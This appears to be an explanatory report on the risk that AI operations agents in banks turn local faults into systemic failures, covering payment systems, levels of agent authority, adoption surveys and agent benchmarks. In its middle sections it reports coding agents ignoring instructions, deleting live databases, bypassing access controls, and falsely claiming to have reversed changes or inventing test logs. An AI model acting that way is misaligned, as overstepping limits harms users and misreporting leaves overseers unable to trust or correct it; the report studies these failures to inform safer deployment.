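# How AI agents acting on critical banking systems could turn local faults into systemic failures

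## What are the systems, and what does it mean for an AI agent to act on them?

Banks move money with computer systems that run to a daily timetable. These systems record customers' transactions, exchange payment instructions with other banks and then transfer the money that the banks owe one another. Most of these steps have a deadline. For decades, operations staff have kept the systems running with scripts and scheduling software, and banks are now handing part of that work to AI agents. An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal step by step, choosing actions and carrying them out through tools. An operations agent is an AI agent that monitors, repairs or changes running computer systems. It may have tools to restart a job, change a configuration, release a payment or deploy code.

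The worry is that one wrong action at a bad moment could grow into a failure that affects other banks. As of late November 2026, there is no known public case of an AI agent causing a systemic banking failure. The worry is based on inference from how the systems work, bank outages with ordinary causes, and agents' mistakes in other industries.

### A salary payment

Electronic payments pass through much the same steps everywhere. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand lists an instruction from the payer, authorisation by the payer's bank, clearing and settlement. During clearing, banks exchange payment instructions and work out what each owes. They then pay each other what they owe, which is settlement. At some point each bank also posts the payment to its core ledger, the master record of its customers' balances.

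An employee in Britain whose pay is due on Thursday 24 December 2026 will probably be paid through Bacs. The system has run since 1968 and carries the wages of nearly 90 per cent of the country's workforce, according to *Bacs System Principles* (2026), a guide from its operator, Pay.UK. A Bacs payment takes three working days. On day one, the employer sends in a file of payments. Bacs accepts files only from registered organisations and uses digital certificates to establish who sent them, so most of the authorisation happens at this stage. It then sorts the payments by receiving bank and sends them to the banks during the day. Each bank has to wait for all its items to arrive before it processes any, because a later item can cancel an earlier one. The banks process the payments on day two. On day three, they credit their customers and, at 09:30, settle with one another.

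The cut-off time is the moment after which a payment or file misses the current processing cycle. Under the 2026 Bacs calendar, a payroll file must be submitted by Tuesday 22 December for employees to be paid on 24 December. If the file is submitted one day later, the pay arrives on Tuesday 29 December, five days late, because weekends and bank holidays do not count as processing days.

Banks generally process the day's transactions in the evening, after the branches close. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British regulator, described the routine in its *Final Notice* (2014) to Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS), NatWest and Ulster Bank, which it fined for a large outage. Banks split this work, called a batch, into jobs that cover deposits and withdrawals, clearing with other banks, payroll and changes of address. Software called a job scheduler queues the jobs and runs them in the order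 their dependencies require. For instance, a job that calculates interest must wait until the day's deposits are in. The batch is complete when all balances are final. The hours the bank sets aside for it, usually overnight, are called the batch window.

Banks still run overnight batches, although that description is twelve years old and some payments now reach accounts within seconds at any hour. McKinsey's *Core banking in the age of AI* lists nightly batch runs among the problems that technology chiefs typically report with their older core systems.

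### A card purchase

On her way to work, the same employee taps her card to pay for a coffee. The terminal sends the details to the café's payment provider, which routes a request through a card network such as Visa to the bank that issued the card. The issuer checks the account, the card's status and its risk rules, then sends back an approval. That approval is only a message, as the online outlet Silicon Canals explains. The issuer commonly places a hold, which lowers the balance she can spend, but no money has yet moved between banks.

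Visa then works out how much each bank owes by subtracting what the bank is due from what its customers spent. Once a day it sends the totals to the Bank of England, which moves the money between accounts that the banks hold there (Bank of England, *How do card payments work?*, 2019). Payments that Visa processes over a weekend all settle on the next business day, so a coffee bought on Saturday can leave one bank owing another until Monday. The café's takings go first into a merchant account, and its card processor regularly transfers them to the café's ordinary account (Lloyds Bank, *How online payments work*, 2025).

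The two payments are vulnerable at different moments. Card authorisation has to work within seconds, all day, so a ten-minute interruption at lunchtime means shops turn customers away at the till. A payroll file can usually wait ten minutes on day one, as long as it meets the cut-off.

### Net settlement, gross settlement and finality

Bacs and Visa use deferred net settlement, in which banks let obligations build up over a cycle and then pay only the differences. Suppose that in one cycle Bank A's customers pay Bank B's customers £100 million, B's customers pay Bank C's £90 million, and C's customers pay A's £80 million. Settling these separately would move £270 million. With netting, A pays in £20 million, and B and C receive £10 million each.

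But the three results depend on one another. If A's payments are taken out of the calculation, B owes £90 million instead of receiving £10 million. Bacs deals with this in two ways. First, every direct participant must have enough in its settlement account at 09:30. If one falls short, settlement fails for all participants, according to *Bacs System Principles*. Second, each participant must set aside cash equal to the most it can owe. If a participant defaults, that cash can be used to complete settlement, as the Bank of England's *Payment and settlement* page explains. A shortfall could therefore delay settlement for every participant that morning, but the reserved cash protects the other banks from bearing the loss.

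Large payments instead go through real-time gross settlement (RTGS), which settles each payment individually and immediately in central bank money, meaning balances held at the central bank. Britain's CHAPS system works this way. It has more than 30 direct participants, and several thousand other institutions use it through them. Customer payments must arrive by 5.40pm and the system closes at 6pm, though banks may set earlier deadlines for their own customers. Settling payments individually removes the risk that builds up between net settlement cycles, but each bank needs more money available during the day, and a shortage at one bank can leave others short.

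RTGS also brings forward settlement finality, the legal point after which a settled payment cannot be revoked. The CPMI, an international committee of central banks, defines final settlement in *A glossary of terms used in payments and settlement systems* as an "irrevocable and unconditional transfer" and describes it as "a legally defined moment". This limits what an operations team can achieve with a rollback, the return of software or data to an earlier state. A bank can restore yesterday's version of its payment software in minutes, but that does not bring back a CHAPS payment the faulty version sent, so the bank would have to ask for the money back. Bacs gives participants more ways to correct a mistake. They can extract a payroll file before the system has processed it, give it a new date, or reverse it afterwards.

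### How an AI agent acts on these systems

There is no agreed definition of an AI agent, as Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Agents usually have some independence in planning, deciding and acting over several steps. The agent's language model receives instructions and a list of tools, and it works in a loop. For example, an alert at 02:10 might show that a payroll job has stopped. The agent reads the job's log and finds an entry about a locked file. It chooses the restart tool, calls it with the name of the job, and reads the result. The agent closes the alert if the result is "completed", but if it is "failed", the agent repeats the loop and may pick a different tool.

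A human operator or a script might take the same steps, and banks used scripts for this purpose long before language models existed. But an agent chooses its steps as it works, whereas an engineer writes the rules for fixed automation beforehand: if this job stops with this error code, restart it once, then call the duty manager. Even if the rule is bad, staff can read it, test it and know what it will do. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, draws the same distinction among systems built on language models. A workflow follows "predefined code paths", while in an agent the model directs its own process and use of tools. An agent can therefore deal with an error that nobody foresaw, which is the reason for buying one, but it can also take actions that staff did not expect.

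In practice, fixed automation and agent decisions mix. The restart tool in the example is an ordinary script that behaves the same way every time, but the agent decides which job to run it on and when. IMDA notes that most business deployments combine fixed rules with some autonomy, and that fixed workflows suit some tasks better than agents do.

The harm a wrong decision can do depends on what the agent is allowed to access or change and on whether a person must approve its actions first. IMDA calls these action-space and autonomy. An agent with read-only access can mislead an engineer but cannot alter a ledger, even if it needs no approval to act. For operations work, it helps to distinguish four levels of authority.

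| Level of authority | What the agent does | Example: the stopped payroll job |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Reads data and explains the problem | Reports that a locked file stopped the job |
| Propose a change | Writes out a specific change for a person to carry out | Drafts the restart command; an engineer runs it |
| Execute after approval | Makes the change itself once a person agrees | Restarts the job when the engineer clicks "approve" |
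| Execute alone | Makes the change without asking | Restarts the job and logs what it did |

The biggest step is from proposing a change to executing one after approval, because the agent then holds credentials that can alter a live system, and the protection is only as good as the approval. IMDA warns that people who must continuously approve agents' actions grow tired of alerts and come to trust the machine too readily. It also prefers to put approval rules in the surrounding system rather than in the agent's written instructions, which the agent may bypass or "forget". Approval requirements also vary widely. On IMDA's scale of human involvement, one agent needs consent before it writes to a database, while another needs it only before it deletes one.

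A single agent can have different levels of autonomy for different tasks. Dayos, a business software company in one of IMDA's case studies, replaced its internal IT help desk with an agent. The agent handles about 60 per cent of requests without an engineer, mostly tasks that are easy to undo, such as password resets. For another 30 per cent, it diagnoses the problem and an engineer must approve the fix. Dayos does not let it handle the remaining 10 per cent, which include deploying code to live systems and changing permissions. This is the company's own account, and Dayos is not a bank, but the tasks it withholds from the agent are close to the ones that matter most in a bank's operations.

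### From a local fault to a systemic failure

This report distinguishes local faults, spillover and systemic failures, because people often call any bank technology outage that makes the news "systemic". A local fault is an error confined to one job, server, application or bank. Spillover is harm that reaches other institutions but falls short of systemic failure. A systemic failure stops many institutions from making or settling payments, and does more than delay their dealings with the bank at fault. This test is stricter than the CPMI's definition of systemic risk, which requires only that one participant's inability to perform causes others to miss their obligations.

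The outage that led to the FCA's fine shows the difference between spillover and systemic failure. In June 2012 a botched reversal of a software upgrade, with no AI involved, disrupted RBS, NatWest and Ulster Bank and affected at least 6.5 million customers in the United Kingdom. The harm spilled over to people who banked elsewhere, because money they were expecting did not arrive and some could not meet their own commitments. The three banks paid about £70.3 million in redress to their UK customers and £460,000 to people and firms who were not their customers. The second figure is under one per cent of the total, though compensation is a rough guide to where the harm fell. The FCA also said the outage could have affected financial stability, because smaller institutions rely on settlement banks like these for access to payment systems, but it did not report that other banks had stopped settling.

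For an agent's mistake to end in a systemic failure, a chain of four links has to hold:

1. The agent takes a wrong action.
2. The bank does not absorb it: its checks, spare systems and staff fail to contain the damage.
3. Nobody undoes the action before a deadline passes.
4. The harm reaches other institutions, and enough of them to stop payments widely.

In the December payroll example, suppose an agent at a bank that submits files for its customers wrongly marks the 22 December file as already sent. If a routine check finds the missing file that afternoon, the bank sends it and the mistake stays a local fault. If staff don't find it until the next morning, they have missed the cut-off. Unless the bank pays the wages by a faster route, employees with accounts at a dozen other banks wait until 29 December to be paid. This is spillover, but no other bank has lost the ability to pay or settle.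 For that to happen, something else would have to go wrong, such as a bank not having enough money in its settlement account at 09:30.

The chance of the whole chain is the chance of the wrong action multiplied by the chance of each later link, given the links before it. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten wrong actions gets past the bank's controls, one in ten of those remains uncorrected past the deadline, and one in ten of those spreads widely. Then one wrong action in a thousand spreads widely. If the agent errs half an hour before the deadline, however, almost every error that gets past the controls will remain uncorrected past the deadline, and the figure rises towards one in a hundred. An average over all hours of the day would hide this effect, and operations agents are likely to be busiest when something has already gone wrong.

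### The Rocket Software white paper

*Agentic AI in Core Banking Operations*, a 2026 white paper from Rocket Software, argues that an agent which acts without full knowledge of the surrounding systems "amplifies the risk of cascading failures". Rocket sells software for modernising older computer systems, including the mainframes on which many banks run their core ledgers. The paper describes four critical moments when an agent could cause harm. During the nightly batch, it might try to repair a crashed job without understanding what depends on it, corrupt the ledgers and delay the opening of markets. In a settlement or clearing window, it might slow processing until the bank misses a deadline. At a payment peak, it might change a network setting and halt transactions. During an incident that crosses several systems, it might attempt a fix when it can deal with only one of them.

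Rocket cites no incidents, data or outside sources for any of this. It also has a commercial interest, since the paper closes by recommending Rocket EVA, its own platform for agents under tight controls. The paper advises adopting agents cautiously, in stages close to the four levels above, from read-only diagnosis to automatic execution of selected low-risk actions.

The examples also don't fully support Rocket's conclusion that "In banking, automation does not fail quietly. It fails systemically." Of its four moments, only the nightly batch includes a stated harm outside the bank, a delayed market opening, and Rocket does not explain how one bank's corrupted ledger would cause that delay. Rocket says a missed clearing deadline leads to financial penalties, but these fall on the bank that missed it. It describes how a wrong action might happen but mostly assumes that systemic failure would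 follow. Its choice of moments is more persuasive than its conclusion, because a bank has the least time to correct a mistake during the nightly batch and the settlement window.

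## What are agents allowed to do in banks, and what has gone wrong so far?

Operations agents are one of four kinds of agent that now interact with banks' systems. Business agents do work that clerks and analysts used to do, such as checking loan applications. Coding agents write and change software. Some customers also let their own agents, which the bank neither chose nor tested, log in to their accounts.

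Operations agents can cause a missed deadline more directly than other agents, because they have access to batch jobs and payment systems. There is also less public evidence about them than about any other kind of agent.

### Authority inside banks

Business agents are the easiest to find. McKinsey's *Banking and AI* describes credit and customer-identity checks that agents have largely automated, but adds that very few of the banks' many pilots have grown into full use. Volkov (2026), an opinion piece by a company founder titled *Banks are adding AI to a model that AI makes obsolete*, reports that Deutsche Bank has agents that assess supplier risks and propose an outcome. A business agent that misjudges a borrower or a supplier can cost the bank money, but it does not stop the bank from paying other banks.

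The most specific account of agents nearer to live systems concerns BNY, a large American bank. PYMNTS's *Banks Adopting AI Agents After Seeing Benefits of AI Chatbots*, citing a Wall Street Journal report, describes two types that BNY had in use by June 2025. One looks for vulnerabilities in the bank's systems, writes code to fix them and asks a human manager for approval. The other validates payment instructions. BNY prevents both from seeing information across the whole company. At the time, JPMorgan Chase was developing agents for particular groups of jobs and planned to decide case by case how much access each agent should have.

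On the four-level scale, BNY's patching agent at least proposes changes. It may also execute them after approval, but the account does not make clear whether the agent or an engineer installs the approved code. The description of the payments agent also omits what happens to an instruction that fails validation. If the agent only flags the instruction, a member of staff can release the payment a minute later, but if it can block payments by itself, one mistaken rule could hold up thousands of them shortly before a cut-off.

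Evident's *Why agentic is so hard*, also from June 2025, reports that BNY and Capital One keep people involved "at every turn". It adds that banks find it hard to connect agents to their mainframes. This probably gives core ledgers some protection for now. But these accounts are 17 months old, and models have become much more capable since, so banks may have loosened the limits.

Software vendors such as Rocket Software describe agents that repair faults on their own, though Rocket gives no data from a bank that allows this. Other vendors are more cautious about the ledger. Norman's *AI in banks?* reports that Sairam Rangachari, product chief of the banking software company Temenos, tells investors that ledgers must be auditable and deterministic (the same input always produces the same result), and that "AI hallucinations have no place in there". Temenos has a commercial interest in saying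 this, because it sells conventional software that agents might replace.

### What the adoption surveys measure

Survey figures suggest agents are already common. *Scaling AI in banking*, published by the IT services company Cognizant, cites University of Cambridge research for the claim that 52 per cent of financial institutions are actively adopting agentic AI.

The 52 per cent figure comes from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), and it includes firms that were only piloting agents. The centre surveyed 628 organisations in 151 jurisdictions, but the figure excludes 276 regulators and companies that sell AI. It covers the other 352, which were 203 fintechs (young financial technology firms) and 149 traditional financial institutions. Of these, 29 per cent were piloting agents and 23 per cent, or about 81 firms, were at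 the two later stages, which the survey calls "Scaling" and "Transforming". Fintechs raise the average, since 57 per cent of them were adopting agents, compared with 45 per cent, or about 67, of the traditional institutions. The fieldwork ran from October 2025 to January 2026, according to Digital Today, a Korean news outlet.

In a second survey, the trade newspaper American Banker asked banking leaders about agentic AI on behalf of SoundHound AI, which sells voice assistants. EMARKETER's *Banks need a plan for agentic AI* reports that 18 per cent said their bank was "actively deploying" it and 33 per cent said they were running pilots. In both surveys, roughly half of the respondents had started with agents, and most of those had not gone beyond a pilot.

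Neither set of figures measures how much authority banks give their agents. A bank whose agent summarises documents and a bank whose agent restarts payment jobs could both count as adopters. Respondents may also mean different things by "agent". In *An agentic bank?*, a feature for the trade publication Risk.net, Alexander and Xiao (2026) advise taking claims of AI adoption "with a pinch of salt", because there is no clear definition and no way to gauge the return on investment. One banking executive told Norman that AI had "become a game of marketing". Even Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, warns against "agent washing", or labelling basic automation as agentic, according to PYMNTS's *AWS and Microsoft Present Agentic AI's Banking Business Case*.

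If these sceptics are right, the headline figures overstate how many agents can act on bank systems. But AI can already affect banks' live systems by writing code that people then install. Software engineering was the financial industry's most mature use of AI in the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey, with 42 per cent of firms reporting full deployment and another 33 per cent still developing it. Those figures cover all AI coding tools, including ones that merely suggest a line of code. The centre also argues that AI now produces so much code, so quickly, that manual review is becoming less effective, though this is its judgement rather than a measured result. The claim matters because human review is the control that BNY described.

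### A study of 547 failures with coding agents

Banks have published so little about their agents' mistakes that the best evidence on what goes wrong comes from ordinary software development. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) collects problems that users of AI coding tools reported on GitHub, a website where developers store code and discuss faults. It covers harm that arose during normal use and excludes deliberate attacks.

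The two researchers, from Case Western Reserve University, gathered 16,586 reports from the public pages of 13 coding models and tools. Three language models voted on which reports looked relevant, cutting the number to 789. The lead author and two other annotators then read those and removed set-up errors, feature requests and ordinary bugs that had done no operational harm, which left 547 incidents. The other two annotators agreed almost perfectly with the lead author on two practice sets before they divided up the rest.

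The annotators rated each incident from 1, for trivial matters of style, to 5, for immediate and irreversible harm. They rated 150 incidents as critical (5) and 176 as high (4), which meant severe damage that people could repair with a lot of manual work. Together these 326 incidents make up just under 60 per cent of the collection.

The most common type of failure was breaking an explicit instruction, which agents did in 221 incidents. They carried out destructive operations, such as deleting files or data without permission, in 134 incidents and got around access controls in 100. 411 incidents degraded a system, 170 caused data loss, 101 breached security and 48 directly cost money. An incident could have several labels, so the counts of failures overlap, as do the counts of consequences.

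One report from September 2025 shows how several failures can combine. A developer asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, to patch a live web service by adding new code without changing existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the system would not start. When the developer objected, the agent said it had reversed the change, but it hadn't. It had also added a software library without checking that it worked in that environment. The live system crashed, and the developer had to roll it back in an emergency.

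For a bank, the false report may be the worst part of this incident. An operations team that believes a change has been undone will look for the fault elsewhere, and could use up the rest of a settlement window doing so. The researchers labelled 86 incidents as "deception", meaning that an agent claimed to have done something without evidence that it had. In 53 incidents, an agent went further and produced false evidence, such as an invented test log. The labels describe what the agents wrote, not what they intended.

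Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that their study cannot show how often coding agents fail. A failure rate requires a count of all the tasks agents attempted, and users do not file GitHub reports about tasks that went well. If users gave these tools a million tasks during the period, 547 failures would be about one in 1,800. With ten million tasks, it would be one in 18,000. Both figures fit the data equally well, and both assume that users reported every failure, which they certainly did not. The 547 failures are the 3.3 per cent of 16,586 complaints that met the study's definition, not a share of all tasks attempted.

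The severity figures have a similar weakness, because people are more likely to report a deleted database than a badly named file. This also undermines the paper's finding that the risk of catastrophic failure "scales directly with environmental autonomy". Fixing bugs and configuring systems accounted for over 65 per cent of the incidents. About two-thirds of the failures in each of these tasks were severe, against fewer than half for documentation. This pattern could arise because the ability to change things makes mistakes worse, or because developers used agents mostly for fixing bugs and complained mainly when the damage was bad.

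Public GitHub pages probably under-represent large companies, which tend to deal with incidents privately. Many of the reports concern Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which the researchers attribute to its popularity. The incidents run only to January 2026, so they provide little evidence about newer models. The study is a useful catalogue of failures that can happen in normal use, but it gives no basis for estimating how likely the first link in the chain is.

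### Replit, AWS and Amazon's shop

Three cases outside banking attracted enough attention for the companies to respond in public.

Replit sells an online service in which an agent builds software from a user's instructions. Al Hasan and Biswas recount that in July 2025 its agent ran unauthorised commands and deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. The user was Jason Lemkin, a technology investor trying out the service. His agent could write to the live database directly, and the freeze existed only as an instruction in their conversation. The agent then wrongly told him that a rollback could not recover the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, and the company began automatically separating development databases from live ones. With that separation, the same bad decision would have destroyed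 a test copy instead of the live database.

The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that AWS engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to a live system in December 2025. The agent decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on, and a service that customers use to examine their cloud spending was down for about 13 hours. Amazon disputes that AI was the cause and attributes the outage to user error. It said that Kiro requires authorisation by default, but the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. It also said that the disruption affected one service in one region in mainland China. AWS afterwards required a second person to review access to live systems.

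Amazon has a point, since an engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the same environment by hand. But the excessive permission only made the deletion possible, and the agent chose to carry it out. Someone with years of experience on that system might have had the same permission and never used it this way.

Amazon's shopping website had several serious outages in a single week in March 2026. During one six-hour outage, customers could not check out, open their accounts or see prices. *Governing AI Agents*, a commentary from the Wharton business school's Accountable AI Lab, cites internal documents that described a "trend of incidents" linked to "Gen-AI assisted changes". Amazon said that only one of the incidents had directly involved AI tools, and that AI-written code had not caused it. According to the company, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an agent had drawn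 from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon added reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes.

If Amazon's account is right, the agent in that incident had the lowest of the four levels of authority, giving advice that a person then acted on. A bank that limits its agents to advising therefore still depends on its engineers to check the advice, and an engineer trying to meet a batch deadline at two in the morning may not check it thoroughly. Wharton goes further and blames the outages on relying on "a powerful but immature technology without proper safeguards". That is hard to reconcile with Amazon's statement that AI tools played a direct part in only one of them, and outsiders cannot check either version without the full incident reports.

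These companies lost data, hours of service and sales, but no other company stopped operating as a result. The cases are evidence for the first two links in the chain, a wrong action and an organisation that fails to absorb it. A bank might absorb such an action better, because banks generally keep test systems apart from live ones and require approval for changes, and Lemkin's project did neither. But RBS also had procedures for changing software, and its staff still botched the reversal of an upgrade in 2012.

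### Customers' own agents

In October 2026 Axios reported that major American banks had found AI agents operating in customers' accounts without the banks' approval. Customers had given most of these agents a username and password, Axios reporter Madison Mills explained in CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*. Other agents connect through an intermediary. Meta's assistant Muse, for instance, can connect to Plaid, a service that shares financial data between banks and apps, to analyse a user's spending, according to Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026).

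Much of the alarm came from the word "unauthorised", which has two meanings here. An agent may act with the customer's permission but without the bank's, which breaks the bank's terms of service. It may also do something the customer never asked for. Axios reported both, but its evidence for the second is weaker. Mills described activity that "appeared to look like" agents acting on their own, and her example was an agent that phoned a bank with a complaint without consulting the account holder. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, replied that customers had permitted most of the activity and that such agents were "in no way cyberattacks". Morgan Stanley said it had seen no unauthorised agents on its platforms. TechRadar's *AI agents are going rogue inside bank accounts* points out that the reports do not establish that anyone lost money.

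The numbers also seem small so far. Rick Wurster, chief executive of the large broker Charles Schwab, said it blocks attempts by the major agents in the "tens and twenties" each week, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*. Wurster gets a daily report on them and called the total "not many", according to a syndicated story on NDTV. These figures cover only the attempts that Schwab noticed. Mother Jones relates that a senior bank official told Axios that banks struggle to tell one agent from another, or a customer's agent from one that has gone rogue.

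Banks have mostly responded by preventing outside agents from acting on accounts. Citigroup does not let outside agents log in to accounts or make transactions, but it allows limited read-only access through approved data-sharing providers. Schwab is building a connection that would let agents look up balances and do research but not move money, IBTimes UK reports. JPMorgan Chase blocks outside agents that try to log in with customers' credentials, and its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, warned in October that "there could be thousands of them". JPMorgan and Wells Fargo are also rewriting their terms to settle who is liable when an agent makes an unwanted transfer, according to Business Today's *US banks clamp down on transactional AI tools*.

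None of this gives an outside agent access to a job scheduler or a settlement account. The agent has only one customer's permissions, so a mistake can empty that customer's account but can't delay anyone else's wages. The harm could become large only if many agents did the same thing at once. Business Today describes one way this might happen, in which agents move idle cash from low-interest accounts to better-paying ones elsewhere. Customers have always been able to do this, but most don't bother, and banks rely on those deposits as cheap funding. A mass shift of deposits by agents is still a prediction, and the banks' blocks make it less likely.

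### Does AI cause outages by forcing rushed patches?

AI could also make bank outages more common without any agent acting on a bank's systems. Language models have made it cheaper and faster to find flaws in software. Companies hurry to install fixes for known flaws before attackers can exploit them, and a fix tested less than usual may break something. This hypothesis gained attention in November 2026 after a run of outages at large American institutions, including one at JPMorgan Chase that coincided with delays at several other banks.

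Officials denied that an attack caused the outages. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told members of Congress that they were "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes", ABC News reported. Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State, said each outage was distinct and had a different cause. He added that security updates can make systems temporarily unstable, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Irish technology site TechCentral.ie. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates America's national banks, called the JPMorgan outage an "isolated incident" but plans to investigate it.

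These statements are compatible with the hypothesis, because four companies could each install a patch hurriedly under the same pressure and still have separate outages with different technical causes.

Reasonable evidence suggests that companies have far more flaws to fix. TechCentral.ie cites data from the security company Qualys showing that Microsoft addressed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in a single month, almost 20 times the figure for the previous year. Another security company, VulnCheck, counted 100,000 publicly documented vulnerabilities in 2026, of which attackers had exploited more than 1,300, or about 1%. That low share suggests that many patches are less urgent than they look. Neither company's total shows how many of the flaws AI found.

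The evidence for the next step, that companies are cutting their testing short, is mostly expert opinion. Yuval Itzchakov, who works at a security company, says firms are putting emergency patches into critical systems without extensive testing. Arun Sundararajan, a professor at New York University, told ABC News that detection had become dramatically better without "a correction system that's equally sped up". Neither gives figures for how long companies tested patches before and after AI tools arrived.

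The outages themselves provide the weakest support. The table sets out the public explanations that ABC News collected.

| Institution | Public explanation | Does it point to a security patch? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Aviation Administration | Replacing copper wire with fibre-optic cable flooded an older system with data | No |
| JPMorgan Chase | A "software bug" | Unclear |
| Apple | An "internal update" | Unclear |
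| National Security Agency | No cause given | Unclear |

The aviation failure that stopped flights across the United States on 13 November is evidence against a single explanation for the whole series. It began with work on cables and came from connecting new equipment to old. The other institutions have released too little information to support or rule out a rushed patch as the cause. A "software bug" could have come from a security fix, a new feature or a fault that had been in the code for years.

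Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, is "fairly confident" that the outages resulted mainly from a push to fix newly revealed vulnerabilities, but she told ABC News that "there is no smoking-gun explanation". Vasant Dhar, a professor of data science at New York University, was more doubtful, saying that "no one has fully explained anything".

The institutions' own change records could settle the matter by showing whether someone had installed a security fix shortly before each outage, how long staff had tested it compared with their usual practice, and whether an AI tool had found the flaw. The OCC's investigation may reveal some of this for JPMorgan. Banks probably do face the pressure that the hypothesis describes, but nobody has yet confirmed that it caused an outage.

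## Why does an agent choose the wrong action when it sees only part of the system?

In the payroll example, the operations agent responds to an alert at 02:10 by restarting a job that stopped on a locked file. Whether restarting it is the right repair depends on why the file is locked, and the log entry may not include the reason. The agent has to act on a few signals from a system whose full state it cannot see, a problem called partial observation. As a result, the agent can choose the wrong action even when the model reasons well and all its tools work.

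### What monitoring data leave out

Operations agents mostly work from metrics, logs and traces. Metrics are regular measurements, such as the share of requests that fail. Logs are messages that programs write as they run. A trace follows one request through all the services that handle it. These sources give a good picture of how the machines are behaving, but they contain very little about what the bank needs from those machines at a given time.

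An agent that sees only part of the system may not see the business calendar. A payroll file can run two hours late on most nights without harming anyone, but on 22 December the same delay could make it miss the last cut-off before Christmas. Legal deadlines are just as hard to see. A report the bank must send its regulator by 07:00 can look like any other low-priority job.

Some dependencies are missing too, because a job scheduler lists only the ones somebody entered. If another team started copying a file from a shared folder six years ago and never told anyone, no dashboard will show that moving the file breaks their job.

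Work in progress leaves few traces. An engineer halfway through correcting a file by hand may leave no sign except the lock on it. Other people's finished changes matter even more because they cause so many faults. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of a large cloud service in which code and configuration bugs together caused 39.5 per cent of severe incidents.

Much of this information is written down. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents in network and computer operations, points to work orders, manuals, handover notes and the comments that programmers attach to their changes. But the information is hard to find because records sit in separate tools, names are inconsistent, and notes on past events are scattered.

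### One locked file, three causes

The locked payroll file could have at least three explanations, and all of them could produce the same alert and the same log entry.

| Why the file is locked | Right response | Where the deciding fact is |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier run crashed and left its lock behind | Remove the lock and restart the job | The log of the earlier run |
| Another job is running late and still writing to the file | Wait | The job scheduler, if someone recorded the dependency |
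| An engineer is correcting the file by hand | Leave it alone and call the engineer | A handover note or a chat message |

Removing the lock solves the problem after a crash. If another job is still writing, it lets the payroll run read half a file.

Suppose past incidents suggest that 70 per cent of such locks come from crashes, 20 per cent from late jobs and 10 per cent from engineers. Removing the lock is then right 70 per cent of the time. Without more information, no agent can do better, however capable it is or however long it thinks, because the three situations look identical in its data. If a handover note rules out the engineer, the chance that removing the lock is right rises to 78 per cent. If the scheduler also rules out a late job, a crash is the only remaining cause.

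Researchers can measure this kind of ambiguity when they create the faults themselves. Tian and colleagues created several faults at once in three test applications, where 39, 47 and 76 per cent of the alerts, respectively, were compatible with more than one active fault.

### How sure should an agent be before it acts?

Before choosing a repair, an agent has to decide whether anything is wrong. Suppose a monitoring system examines 10,000 unusual conditions, of which 100 are real faults. A detector that catches 95 per cent of faults flags 95 of them. If it also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 9,900 conditions, that adds 495 false alarms. Only 95 of the 590 flagged conditions, or about 16 per cent, are real faults. An agent that tried to repair everything the detector flagged would be changing a healthy system in the other 495 cases.

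A second check helps a great deal if it uses different evidence. If a second, equally accurate check also flags the condition, the probability of a real fault rises to about 78 per cent, and a third raises it to nearly 99 per cent. These figures assume that the checks make their mistakes independently. Two dashboards that draw on the same data feed will be wrong at the same time, so the second adds almost no evidence.

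How much certainty is enough depends on the stakes. Let B be what the bank saves if the action is right, H what it loses if the action is wrong, and p the probability that it is right. Acting pays on average when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, which is the same as

p > H / (B + H).

If a wrong action does 20 times as much harm as a right one prevents, the agent should act only when it is more than 20/21, or about 95 per cent, sure. In the example above, it would need three independent flags to be that sure. Even then, p has to be the probability that the fault exists and that the agent has chosen the right repair. An agent that is 99 per cent sure something is broken, but only 70 per cent sure why, has about a 69 per cent chance of doing the right thing.

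The formula can also justify trying a restart on weak evidence if the restart is harmless, because H is then close to zero. Timing matters too, because B is the gain compared with waiting. At 02:10, waiting twenty minutes for an engineer does little harm. Ten minutes before a cut-off, waiting may mean missing it, and B could grow until it equals H. The threshold then falls to 50 per cent, unless the deadline also makes a mistake more harmful.

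In practice the agent has to estimate H, which is hard when it sees only part of the system. If it doesn't know about the other team's copy of the file, it will leave that team's losses out of its sum. So it will tend to underestimate the harm in the cases where it knows least about the system.

### Three tests of operations agents

Three tests measure how well AI agents do site reliability engineering (SRE), the work of keeping live software services running. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 90 separate problems. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian and colleagues, 2026) instead kept agents on duty while faults accumulated. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) used fewer incidents but stronger models and stricter checks on the repairs.

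Each of the three environments runs applications made up of many small services on Kubernetes, a widely used program that starts, stops and restarts services across a group of machines. None is a bank or has a ledger, overnight batch or settlement deadline. The researchers break something and the agent tries to repair it. On the four-level scale of authority, all the agents can execute changes alone.

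| | SREGym (May) | SRE-Marathon (September) | Incident-Arena (October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | Demonstration sites, including a social network and hotel bookings | Two demonstration shops and a train-ticket site | Real open-source shop and business software, and a chat service like Slack |
| Task | 90 problems, each handled separately | About 60 overlapping faults in an hour | 20 incidents, with an hour for each |
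| Models | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2.5, GPT-5.6 Luna | Ten, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Permissions | Any Kubernetes command | 19 tools, with software limits on changes | Narrow permissions that vary by task |
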